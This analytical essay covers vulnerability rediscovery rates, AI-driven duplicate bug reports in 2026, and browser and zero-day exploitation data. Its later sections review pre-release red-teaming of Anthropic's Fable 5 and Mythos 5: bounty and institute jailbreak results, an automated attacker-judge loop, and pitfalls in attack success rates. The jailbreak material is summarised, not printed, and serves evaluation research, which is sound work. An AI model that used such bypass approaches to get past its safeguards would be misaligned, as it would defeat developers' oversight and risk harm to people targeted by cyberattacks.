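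Some evidence suggests that the assumption is weak. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found significant differences between the browser flaws that outside researchers report and those that attackers exploit. There is little direct evidence about governments' stocks of flaws. Herr and colleagues mention five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Someone else had already found one of the five, or 20%, but five flaws are too few to support an estimate, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical they were of its stock.

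### Reconciling 5.7% with 12.7%

Herr and colleagues thought the RAND figure was too low and attributed most of the disagreement to different data and methods. But removing three of the limitations in their own data would probably raise their 12.7% estimate, making the gap harder to explain.

They stop observing a flaw when the software's maker publishes a fix. BUSBY's flaws usually went unfixed until somebody else found them, so Ablon and Bogart could keep observing them for years.

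Excluding minor flaws probably lowered the average too. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues its own rediscovery rates, which were 16.9% for the most severe flaws, 28.1% for the next tier and 25.8% for the third. The four software projects may not follow the same pattern.

Using disclosure as a proxy for discovery also lowers the figure. A criminal who finds a flaw and keeps quiet doesn't appear in a bug database, so a flaw found by one researcher and three criminals is counted as having one finder. The RAND figure also misses second finders who keep quiet, but it includes secret first finds because it starts from the flaws BUSBY found and kept secret.

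The gap could be due to the different kinds of flaws in each dataset. Herr and colleagues' data include only flaws that someone reported to the maker, and many of the people who report flaws use similar tools and look in similar places. BUSBY was looking for flaws that it could turn into working attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups like BUSBY look for different flaws from public researchers and use different methods, for example reading code where others rely on fuzzing, the kind of automated testing that ClusterFuzz does. In the probability model, the covariance would then be lower between BUSBY and the public than between one public researcher and another.

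This explanation is plausible, but the gap it explains may be much smaller than it looks. If the yearly figure for BUSBY's stock is closer to 13.5%, it is about the same as the 12.7% from the public records. The two datasets differ so much that this agreement would be partly a coincidence, but the RAND study would no longer be good evidence that secret flaws are unusually safe from rediscovery.

Neither study measured recall, the share of publicly found flaws that a private group had already found. Ablon and Bogart came closest to the situation of an internal red team, because they compared one group's private finds with what everyone else found later. But they divided the overlap by the number of flaws BUSBY had found, rather than by the far larger number the public had found. The public eventually found the flaws behind about 40% of BUSBY's 207 exploits, or about 83. That is a tiny share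 of the public's finds, since the four projects that Herr and colleagues studied had 4,209 recorded vulnerabilities between them.

### What AI tools changed in 2026

All these figures predate AI models that can find vulnerabilities in large numbers. In the spring of 2026, several open-source maintainers noticed that duplicate reports had become much more common.

In the April statement that Willison reproduced, Willy Tarreau said the Linux kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, with duplicates every day. In May, Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation*, a discussion on the kernel's mailing list, that the security list had received about one duplicate a day during the previous week, and that some bugs had two duplicates.

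If five to ten reports arrive each day and one repeats an earlier report, then roughly 11% to 25% of the four to nine distinct bugs reported each day have a second finder. This estimate assumes that the volume in May was the same as in April. Tarreau compared the flood of reports in May to standing under Niagara Falls, so the volume may well have been higher, which would lower the percentage.

The estimate is close to the 2017 rates, which is surprising given how alarmed the maintainers were. But duplicate reports now arrive much faster. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email thread among open-source security specialists, wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the Chrome data, a second party had reported only 6.9% of the flaws after a month.

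The kernel's figures also cover more than vulnerabilities. According to documentation Tarreau proposed in early May, most bugs sent to the security list are ordinary bugs that the senders mistook for security problems. The duplicates on the list therefore do not give a rediscovery rate for vulnerabilities.

Douglas Bagnall (2026), writing in the same thread about Samba, a program that lets different operating systems share files, estimated that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" were reaching the project more than once. This estimate allows a cleaner comparison with the work of Ozment and of Herr and colleagues because it also covers only genuine vulnerabilities, and it is well above any rate in the 2017 table. He added that the invalid reports were so far "all invalid in their own ways", which makes sense if the tools find the same real flaws but invent different false ones.

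Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported in that thread, without giving numbers, that independent groups using AI models were finding the same flaw during the embargo. An embargo is the period when the finder and the software's maker keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

These are maintainers' accounts of the reports they were receiving, and they are much less rigorous than the earlier studies. Bagnall did not give a count or a period, and none of the maintainers describes checking whether the finders had worked independently. People are also more likely to mention duplicates when they are getting a lot of them. Still, the accounts come from three separate projects within about three weeks, and they all describe the same change.

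Some of the kernel duplicates may not be rediscoveries. In a statement quoted by Slashdot, Linus Torvalds complained that people spend their time telling bug reporters that a bug "was already fixed a week/month ago". Anyone who finds a bug after the fix is public could have learned of it from the fix, and the earlier studies would usually have excluded such a report. Kroah-Hartman suggested another possible explanation in the mailing-list discussion, that AI companies feed the models' output back into later versions and so pass one user's find to another, but he gave no evidence for this.

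A small experiment by Tarreau points towards real rediscovery. He used a model running on his own computer to search all of the kernel's networking code for one class of bug, and it found a bug that others had recently published. He says he gave it no hint. His choice of bug class and part of the kernel may have helped, but someone else with the same model could easily have made the same choice.

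### Whether a flaw found by AI is still a secret

Torvalds concluded from the duplicates that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. He proposed that the kernel project discuss such bugs in public from the start, and Kroah-Hartman agreed. One of their reasons is that reporters cannot see what others have already sent to a private list, so secrecy causes duplicate reports.

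Private reporting also preserves evidence of independent discovery, because two people who report the same bug to a private list can't have copied each other's reports. If kernel developers move these reports to public lists, duplicates should fall, even though just as many people will be able to find each bug. Researchers who later count duplicate reports could then mistake the effect of the new policy for a drop in rediscovery.

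One participant in the kernel discussion objected that publishing a bug draws attention to something that few people may know about. Tarreau replied that a bug found by one AI model is very likely to be found by another user, and that someone may already be using it. Samba's experience supports this only in part, since two thirds of its valid bugs had only one finder as far as Bagnall could tell. Some of those may have had other finders who kept quiet, but calling bugs found with AI "by definition not secret" goes further than the evidence. Bagnall saw a reason to keep coordinating the release of fixes, because AI models also make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix.

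### Why more searching produces more duplicates

More searchers would produce more duplicates even if nobody's tools improved. As an artificial example, suppose a machine takes two hours on average to find the easiest flaw in a program, four hours to find the next, and eight to find the one after that, with the time doubling for each further flaw. One machine running for 1,024 hours, about six weeks, would find about ten flaws.

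Finding the same ten flaws takes three weeks with two machines and an hour with 1,024. The time to find the easy flaws falls in proportion to the number of machines, so rediscovering them quickly takes about as much total machine time as rediscovering them slowly.

Finding new flaws takes much more machine time. Two machines running for the full six weeks will find about eleven flaws, only one more than a single machine would. Each further flaw requires doubling the number of machines again, so 1,024 machines will find only about twenty in six weeks, although the original ten become almost trivial to find.

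Now suppose the 1,024 machines belong to 1,024 people who don't talk to each other. Each person finds and reports about ten flaws. The maintainers receive around ten thousand reports describing about twenty different flaws, so nearly all the reports are duplicates. In real projects, difficulty won't double so neatly, and maintainers fix flaws while people are still searching. But as long as some flaws are much harder to find than others, adding searchers will increase the number of duplicates much faster than the number of new flaws.

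Unlike adding more machines, a better tool can make a hard flaw easy to find. Ozment suspected in 2005 that new techniques cause bursts of rediscovery. When researchers learn of a new type of flaw, many of them look for it in the same popular products and find the obvious examples first. The release of a stronger AI model could cause such bursts for many types of flaw at once, since everyone with access would start looking for the newly easy flaws at about the same time.

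An internal team that runs the new model before outsiders get it could therefore find many of the flaws that outsiders would otherwise report in the first weeks. The team would have to fix them quickly, because someone else may now find the same flaws within days.

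## Browser flaws found inside, found outside and exploited

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, by Soodeh Atefi and colleagues, is the closest direct test so far of whether internal teams, outside researchers and attackers find the same flaws. For two web browsers, it separates the flaws the software maker found from those found by others, and it shows which flaws attackers later exploited. The rediscovery studies rarely make that separation, and they can't show which flaws were exploited.

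Atefi and colleagues start from the premise that an outside report has little value if the maker's own staff would soon have found the flaw anyway, or if no attacker would ever have found it. A bug bounty is therefore most useful when outside researchers find flaws that attackers also find but the internal team does not.

### Sorting the reports

The data come from the public bug trackers of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. They cover 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022, including repeat reports of the same flaw.

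The researchers classified Chromium reports as internal or external mainly by email address. They counted Google and Chromium addresses as internal, along with ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system. Some outsiders' reports carried internal addresses, because when an outsider wrote to Google privately, a staff member or ClusterFuzz often filed the report. The researchers searched the comments for phrases such as "credits to" and identified the real reporter for 98% of the outside reports. One reporter had left Chrome's security team in 2013 and later earned rewards as an outsider.

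The researchers used bounty labels and comments to identify about 650 Firefox reports that looked internal but came from outsiders. They estimated that the final sorting was 97% accurate.

Internal staff and tools supplied 52% of the Chromium reports and 70% of the Firefox reports. Mosk attributed only 4% of published vulnerabilities to makers' own teams, and 13% at large US firms. The measures differ because the trackers count reports and include flaws in versions that most people never use. But the gap supports the suspicion that published vulnerabilities leave out most of what internal teams find.

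Atefi and colleagues looked for exploited flaws first in a catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They then searched the trackers' comments for phrases such as "exploited in the wild" and checked the matches by hand. In total, they identified 37 exploited flaws for Chromium and 18 for Firefox.

### What insiders and outsiders reported

In Chromium, buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for a piece of data, were the most common flaw in internal reports, at 32.5%. Among outside reports, they came a close second to the use of memory that the program had already released. In Firefox, buffer errors were the most common type for both groups, but insiders reported the most flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, while outsiders reported the most in the code that represents a page's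 structure.

The two groups also differed in severity, programming language and versions affected. All five differences were statistically significant in both browsers, but with thousands of reports in each group, a test can detect differences too small to matter.

In Chromium, 78.9% of outside reports concerned flaws in the stable release, compared with 50.1% of internal reports. In Firefox, the shares were about 58% and 46%. The remaining reports concerned development versions, whose users are mainly testers and bug hunters.

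Much of this probably reflects which versions people examined. Over the whole period, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in Chromium's stable releases, but only 198 reported flaws in development versions. Google's staff and ClusterFuzz can test code before it reaches the public, and about half of their reports were of flaws found at that stage.

When Atefi and colleagues looked only at stable releases, buffer errors became the most common type for both groups in Chromium. The other four differences remained significant in both browsers, so the release channel doesn't fully explain them.

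Incentives may explain part of the remaining difference. Both bounty programmes pay mainly according to severity, and outsiders reported more of the critical flaws than insiders did.

Experience is another likely cause. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people, some of them software testers and some outside hackers, about how they find vulnerabilities. Both groups followed similar steps but got different results. Votipka and colleagues attributed this largely to the groups' different experience, which had left them with different knowledge of security.

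Interviews with 25 people can't show how much of the difference in the browser data comes from experience. Some of it must come from automated fuzzing, since Atefi and colleagues count flaws found by ClusterFuzz together with those found by Google's staff. Fuzzing is good at triggering buffer errors, so their high share in internal reports may result more from ClusterFuzz than from what Google's security engineers notice.

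### What attackers exploited

| | Exploited flaws | Outside reports | All flaws not known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, in the stable release | 100% | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Chromium, high severity | 71.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| Firefox, in the stable release | 88.9% | 57.5% | 49.4% |
| Firefox, critical severity | 62.5% | 25.8% | 25.7% |

The severity rows use different levels because the two projects rate flaws differently. Google calls fewer than 2% of Chromium's rated flaws critical, while Mozilla calls about a quarter of Firefox's critical.

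The differences between exploited flaws and outside reports in this table are statistically significant for both browsers. Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties would work better if they steered researchers towards the kinds of flaws that attackers exploit.

They also found that XPConnect, which lets the browser's JavaScript and C++ code work together, had the most exploited flaws of any Firefox component, though outsiders rarely reported flaws there. In Chromium, the engine that displays web pages had both the most exploited flaws and the most outside reports.

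The types of coding error look much more alike between exploited flaws and outside reports. Buffer errors were the most common type among exploited flaws in both browsers, and the most common or a close second among outside reports. Atefi and colleagues could not test whether the two groups differed in type or component, because too many categories were empty.

An appendix compares exploited flaws with all other flaws, whoever reported them. The affected component differs significantly between the two groups in both browsers, though only just in Chromium (p = 0.04). Severity differs significantly in Firefox but not quite in Chromium (p = 0.06). The type of error does not differ significantly in either browser (p = 0.87 and 0.99), so there is no sign that attackers rely on different kinds of mistakes from those others report. With so few exploited flaws, though, the test could easily miss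 a real difference.

Atefi and colleagues did not compare exploited flaws with internal reports alone, which would be the most useful comparison for judging internal teams. The table allows a rough estimate for Chromium. High-severity flaws make up 45.3% of outside reports but 49.9% of all flaws not known to be exploited, so they probably make up more than 50% of internal reports. Google's finds resemble the exploited flaws slightly more than outsiders' finds do by that one measure.

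### How much the comparison can bear

The small samples make the size of these differences very uncertain. No whole number of flaws out of 18 gives 62.5%, so some of the exploited Firefox flaws must have lacked a usable severity rating, and the figure represents at most ten flaws out of 16. The 95% confidence interval for ten out of 16 is about 39% to 82%. Even 39% is well above the 25.8% among outside reports, so the difference is probably real, but it could be only a third as large as it looks. The XPConnect result is weaker still, because each exploited Firefox flaw is more than 5% of the total and two or three could be enough to put a component at the top.

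Severity ratings may also depend on exploitation, because engineers who know that attackers are using a flaw have a reason to rate it higher. They don't always do so. The News International's *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google rated a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine as only medium, although attackers were already using it. We can't tell from one case how often exploitation raises the rating.

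Even if the ratings are fair, attackers choose which of the flaws they find to use. An attacker who finds fifty flaws and uses only the two most severe would look the same in the data as one who finds only severe flaws. The severity figures could therefore reflect which flaws attackers prefer to use, even if there is no difference in what they are able to find.

The figures for stable releases are close to true by definition, because those are the releases attackers' targets run. Taken at face value, the figures would suggest that outside researchers should spend less time on development versions. Atefi and colleagues recommend the opposite, arguing that some fairly easy flaws get through development unnoticed. It is reasonable to want those flaws found earlier, but the recommendation doesn't follow from where attackers strike.

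The selection effect applies here too, since attackers mostly get to use the flaws that nobody fixed in time.

The study's most serious limitation is that it compares types of flaws and does not match individual flaws. Suppose outside researchers had found all 37 of the exploited Chromium flaws, along with thousands of others. Their recall would be 100%, yet the exploited flaws could still be more severe on average than the rest of their finds. Two groups could also report the same proportion of buffer errors without having any flaws in common. So the similarity between two mixes of flaws doesn't show whether recall is high or low.

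The same trackers could support a better test, which would check whether the internal team had reported each exploited flaw before the attacks began. There are only 55 flaws to check, but it is often unknown when the attacks began.

### Google's count of exploited zero-days

Google also keeps a record of exploited zero-days across the industry. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was public, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Nearly half of the 2025 vulnerabilities affected business software and equipment.

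Browsers accounted for less than 10%, or eight at most. Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* gives higher counts for earlier years, with 26 browser zero-days in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browsers have become harder to attack, which would be to the credit of the people securing them. But they also think attackers have become better at hiding, so attackers may still be using browser flaws without being detected.

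The record includes only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, and some come to light late. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) reports Google's first counts of exploited zero-days, which were 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024. Google later raised them to 100 and 78. These revisions are small, but they leave out attacks that nobody has noticed yet. Charrier and colleagues say their count for devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, is probably too low because most of these devices can't run the usual monitoring software.

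The count of flaws can also rise without an increase in attacks if investigators find more of the flaws used in each attack. Some of the 2025 attacks on phones combined three or more flaws, and researchers recovered more of these complete combinations than in earlier years.

The decline in browser zero-days may have ended in 2026. *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported that year's sixth zero-day in Chrome alone on 4 September. Google fixed another within days, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Patches Exploited Chrome Zero-Day* (2026) covers one more in November, which brings the total to at least eight.

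Markovic (2026) reports in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* that the second September update fixed 230 vulnerabilities, one of which attackers were known to be using. Attackers might never have found most of the other 229, or might have known about some of them without anyone noticing, so we can't conclude that defenders beat attackers to 229 of the 230 flaws. A company could use a new tool to fix twice as many flaws and still miss every flaw that attackers were going to use.

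### Variants of flaws already fixed

Many exploited zero-days closely resemble flaws that somebody had already reported. Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, calls these variants. Stone (2022), who worked on the team, found that at least nine of the 18 exploited zero-days disclosed by 15 June 2022 were variants of flaws that makers had already patched. In a separate post, Stone (2022) put the share for 2020 at 25%. Security Affairs reported that the share for all of 2022 was 41%, or 17 out of 41.

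Variants usually arise because a fix is incomplete. iTnews' *Poor patching creates easy zero-day vulnerability reuse* reports Stone's finding that many fixes stop the demonstration that came with a report but leave the underlying cause in place, so an attacker can reach the same weakness by another route. Four of the zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws from 2021. A flaw can also return because a complete fix is later lost, as happened with one of the 2022 zero-days, which the maker had fixed in 2013.

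Beer (2022), of Project Zero, thought the high share of variants fitted what the team already knew about attackers, who "take the path of least resistance". A published fix shows attackers where a weakness was, and looking nearby is easier than starting from nothing. Attackers who find variants are therefore often not searching independently of the defenders. A defender who finds and fixes one flaw can make related flaws easier for attackers to find.

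Whether defenders had already found a variant depends on what counts as a match. If only the identical flaw counts, they had found at least one of the 17, the one that came back after the 2013 fix, but probably not most of the others. If any closely related flaw counts, somebody had found a match for all 17, which make up 41% of the zero-days exploited in 2022. The finder was not necessarily the maker's own team, though it may well have been in at least one case, because an exploited flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, was related to a bug that a failed test revealed in 2016.

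Missing a variant of a known flaw is a different kind of failure for an internal team than missing a flaw no one had ever seen. More searching for unknown flaws might not have helped, because the team or someone else had already found the original problem. That problem needed a thorough fix and a search for similar flaws nearby.

### A flaw that attackers already held

There is rarely public evidence that a defender found a flaw while attackers were keeping it secret. Google described one case in July 2025, when Walker (2025) wrote in *A summer of security* that the company's AI agent Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that was "known only to threat actors and was at risk of being exploited".

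Google's search for this flaw relied on clues from the attackers' activity, so the find was not an independent rediscovery. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had seen traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. The group passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. MITRE's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits a Google analyst as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

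Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were, so outsiders can't judge how far the clues narrowed the search. If they pointed to SQLite and a particular kind of error, Big Sleep had a much easier job than an internal red team that starts with no information. The case is good evidence that spying on attackers helps defenders find the flaws attackers have found, but it does little to show that Big Sleep would have found this one unaided.

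An earlier find is better evidence of what the tool could do by itself. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, in a version not yet released. Kovacs reports that Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed. There is no sign that any attacker knew about this flaw, so it isn't evidence that the tool finds the flaws attackers find.

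In late June 2025, SQLite's developers fixed the flaw that attackers knew about, but many phones got the fix much later. Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026) compared the patches and concluded that CVE-2025-48595, a flaw in Android's June 2026 security bulletin, was the same SQLite flaw. If so, Android's public fix came 339 days after SQLite's.

Attackers may have used the flaw in the meantime. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026) relayed Android's warning that CVE-2025-48595 "may be under limited, targeted exploitation". CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. Neither notice gives a date for the attacks, so they could have happened before or after Google found the flaw.

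If Divested is right about the match, the two identifiers would mislead anyone trying to measure overlap. In April 2026, CISA's assessment of the original SQLite entry recorded a demonstration of the flaw but no active exploitation. A researcher who matched Google's finds to the exploited list by identifier would conclude that Google had found a flaw nobody exploited and missed a different one that attackers did exploit.

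## What a lab's red team tests before release

Nobody can try every prompt on an AI model before its release, so testers try a sample. The sample depends on decisions the developer makes before testing starts, such as which harms to look for, whom to invite, and how much time and access to give the testers.

Anthropic (2026) reports many of these decisions in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while only a small number of vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic considered test attacks on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards essential to deciding whether it could release the model to everyone.

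### Choosing the harms

Anthropic decided what the safeguards should block, and therefore what would count as a failure. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company divides cyber activity into four groups, ranging from prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, to benign ones. Besides prohibited uses, it blocks a group it calls high-risk dual use, which includes breaking into a client's network to test its security. Anthropic argues that this work differs from a crime only in who does it and on whose authority. A tester who gets Fable 5 to do this routine security work has therefore found a failure, even if the work would be legal and useful.

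Anthropic then wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or developing ransomware, and most of the testers worked from these. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 didn't complete one, the likely reason was the safeguards and not a lack of ability.

This is a sensible control, but it leaves out the tasks that only the new model can do, which may be the most dangerous ones. Those tasks may also be easier to block, because long tasks give a classifier more to detect. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where nobody was trying to hide anything, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

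Anthropic calls the tasks realistic in the card, but SC Media quotes the company as saying that they are "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". The quote may refer only to the shorter tasks. Either way, a good result on the tasks is weaker evidence about an attacker with a complicated plan.

### Who attacked, and for how long

| Tester | Effort | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
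| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | A few hours, then about two days | Fable 5's final safeguards | Answers to single requests within hours, later some multi-step work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks |
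| Anthropic's automated red team | Up to 400 turns a run | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | A working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | No success on a ransomware task |
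| ALICE | No figure | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5's final safeguards | No harmful single request answered |

AISI and the unnamed partner both sent single harmful requests to the final safeguards. AISI got answers within hours, but the partner got none. The obvious difference is that AISI developed its own jailbreak, while the partner tried 30 already public jailbreaks. A developer can run public jailbreaks itself, so the partner's result adds little information about whether an attacker with a new jailbreak would succeed.

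Many of the others attacked a substitute for the launch system. Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. The probe monitors the model's internal activity and selects which traffic the classifier examines. Anthropic believes the two systems are similar, but a jailbreak could depend on the differences between them. Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch configuration.

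The bounty participants also had less access than a paying customer. They couldn't send messages through Anthropic's API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The 100,000 attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, so many must have been short. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic turned it into hourly paid work to keep people interested. That change probably matters, because people paid only for success have good reason to give up on a hard target.

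Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. No tester reported a universal jailbreak, but after only a few hours AISI had a jailbreak that worked on questions in several areas of hacking. Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's expectation depends on whether this narrower jailbreak counts as a failure. It would have been enough for someone who wanted individual answers, but not for someone who wanted the model to run a whole attack.

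AISI warned against judging how robust the safeguards were by its time and effort, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to long tasks. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the Amazon researchers' bypass then prompted US export controls.

The list of testers can change from one release to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic left the UK's AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic described the models released that month, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as its strongest yet at cyber tasks. AISI had been one of the more successful attackers on Fable 5, so a clean result would be less reassuring without its participation.

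AISI appears again in the November system card for version 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review focused on what is new, places AISI's work among the alignment tests, which cover how a model behaves of its own accord. These tests are designed to detect a different kind of failure from the jailbreaks AISI found in June.

### Attacks by other models

Automated red-teaming replaces the human attacker with a loop:

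1. The tester picks a harmful goal from a list.
2. An attacker model writes a message meant to get the target model to help with that goal.
3. The target replies.
4. A judge, often another model, scores the reply.
5. The attacker uses the result to write its next message, and the loop repeats until the judge records a success or the attacker runs out of turns.

The main advantage is volume. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) applies an open-source toolkit of this kind to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using four families of attack and 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. One person spending ten minutes on each goal would need about 1,300 hours to try them all once.

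Anthropic built an attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that tries to help with any request. The attacker can undo a step or start again when the safeguards block it. With this attacker, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Fable 5 completed 5%.

People set the limits of this search beforehand. If a possible misuse isn't on the list of goals, more runs of the loop won't reveal it. The judge also limits the search, because its scores guide the attacker. If it scores a harmful reply as harmless, the attacker may abandon an approach that was working, and if it scores a useless reply as harmful, the attacker may stop too early or pursue a dead end.

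Anthropic's attacker and target are also both Claude models. They probably share much of their training, so the tests may miss attacks that a Claude model would not generate. In Echo's comparison, three AI models mostly found different flaws in the same software, which suggests that using attackers from several developers would uncover more flaws. The public bounty partly did this by letting participants use other models as helpers, provided that the tested model did the important reasoning.

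Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers partly on attacks from its automated red-teamers. If the same attacker, or a close relative, then tests the classifiers, it may fail partly because they have learned to recognise its habits. Littlewood and colleagues found much the same in software testing, where a second pass with the same method finds fewer faults than chance would suggest. The drop from 57% to 5% is too large to dismiss, but an attacker with different habits could do better.

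### What an attack success rate measures

The 5% is an attack success rate, the usual way to report the results of such tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, argues that researchers often draw conclusions that these rates can't support.

They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on which harmful goals the attacker might have, what the attacker can do, and what counts as success. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and each test measures it accurately. Otherwise, a rate may apply only to the test that produced it.

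One of their examples is a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The researchers generated one reply per goal for the method that scored 31%, but for the other they generated 392 per goal and judged the one that looked most harmful. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392). So the figures don't show which method is better.

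Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without jailbreaks, to Llama 2 7B, an older open model. They counted a request as a success if any of 50 replies complied, and 83% of the requests succeeded. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best one had a success rate of 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

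The list of harmful goals can also be faulty. Those 160 requests came from the earlier study, where each was meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about politics. A high success rate on such a list may mean only that the model answers harmless requests.

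Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. If the true success rate is α, then on average:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

In their illustration, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The problem gets worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, and a judge correctly flags 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate will be almost 6%, and about 85% of the recorded successes will be false.

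Anthropic's comparison of its own models holds up fairly well against these objections, since the tasks and the attacker were the same for every target. The main doubts are whether the judging was equally accurate for each model and how far the classifiers' training had prepared them for this attacker.

The 5% is not comparable with the public bounty's 0.002% (two successes in 100,000 attempts), because the 5% is a share of tasks rather than attempts. The automated attacker could also spend up to 400 turns on a single run at one task.

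Neither number measures how often real attackers would succeed. If each submission to the private bounty had the same independent chance of success, its record of zero successes in 2,000 would put that chance below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, another 1,000 submissions would still have a 78% chance of producing at least one jailbreak. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each other and repeat what works.

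Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend their criticism to red teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists. AISI didn't need a success rate to show that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards within hours.

### What happens to a finding

According to the same system card, Anthropic used some attacks as training data for the classifiers and in other cases changed the system prompt. For example, its reviewers found that Fable 5 gave overly specific guidance on using illegal drugs in answers meant to reduce harm, so Anthropic instructed it to withhold details such as doses while still giving information that could save a life.

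That repair applies to Anthropic's own app, but developers who build on the model through the programming interface write their own instructions. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time with the app's system prompt but only 58% of the time without a system prompt. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, responded appropriately 70% of the time without one. The margins of error are around 14 percentage points, so the decline could be due to chance, though Anthropic's experts also judged the newer model slightly weaker after reading the transcripts.

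Anthropic released the model and said it was working on these problems for future versions, so they are known and accepted failures. An outsider who reports encountering one through the programming interface is reporting something the internal testers already knew about. AISI's jailbreak is also a known and accepted failure, though invited outsiders found it.

Later reports of jailbreaks are harder to classify because Anthropic describes the successful attacks only in general terms. This avoids helping attackers, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a new jailbreak matches an old one.

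Majumdar and colleagues want developers to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problems. Without those steps, they argue, red teaming is only for show. They also think red teaming should start before the model is finished. It would begin when someone first proposes the system, by asking whether it needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired.

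### Testers rarely involve users

Interviews with practitioners suggest that late testing is common and that it affects what testers can achieve. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. The participants included company staff, contractors and university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

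Few of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed used research on users to decide which harms to look for. Some tried to imagine a user's point of view, but when asked whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to the customers of an online shop. One exception was a contractor whose company recruited particularly aggressive users to work among its professional testers. This brings in people who want to break the system, but it leaves out users who would come across a failure while trying to do something else.

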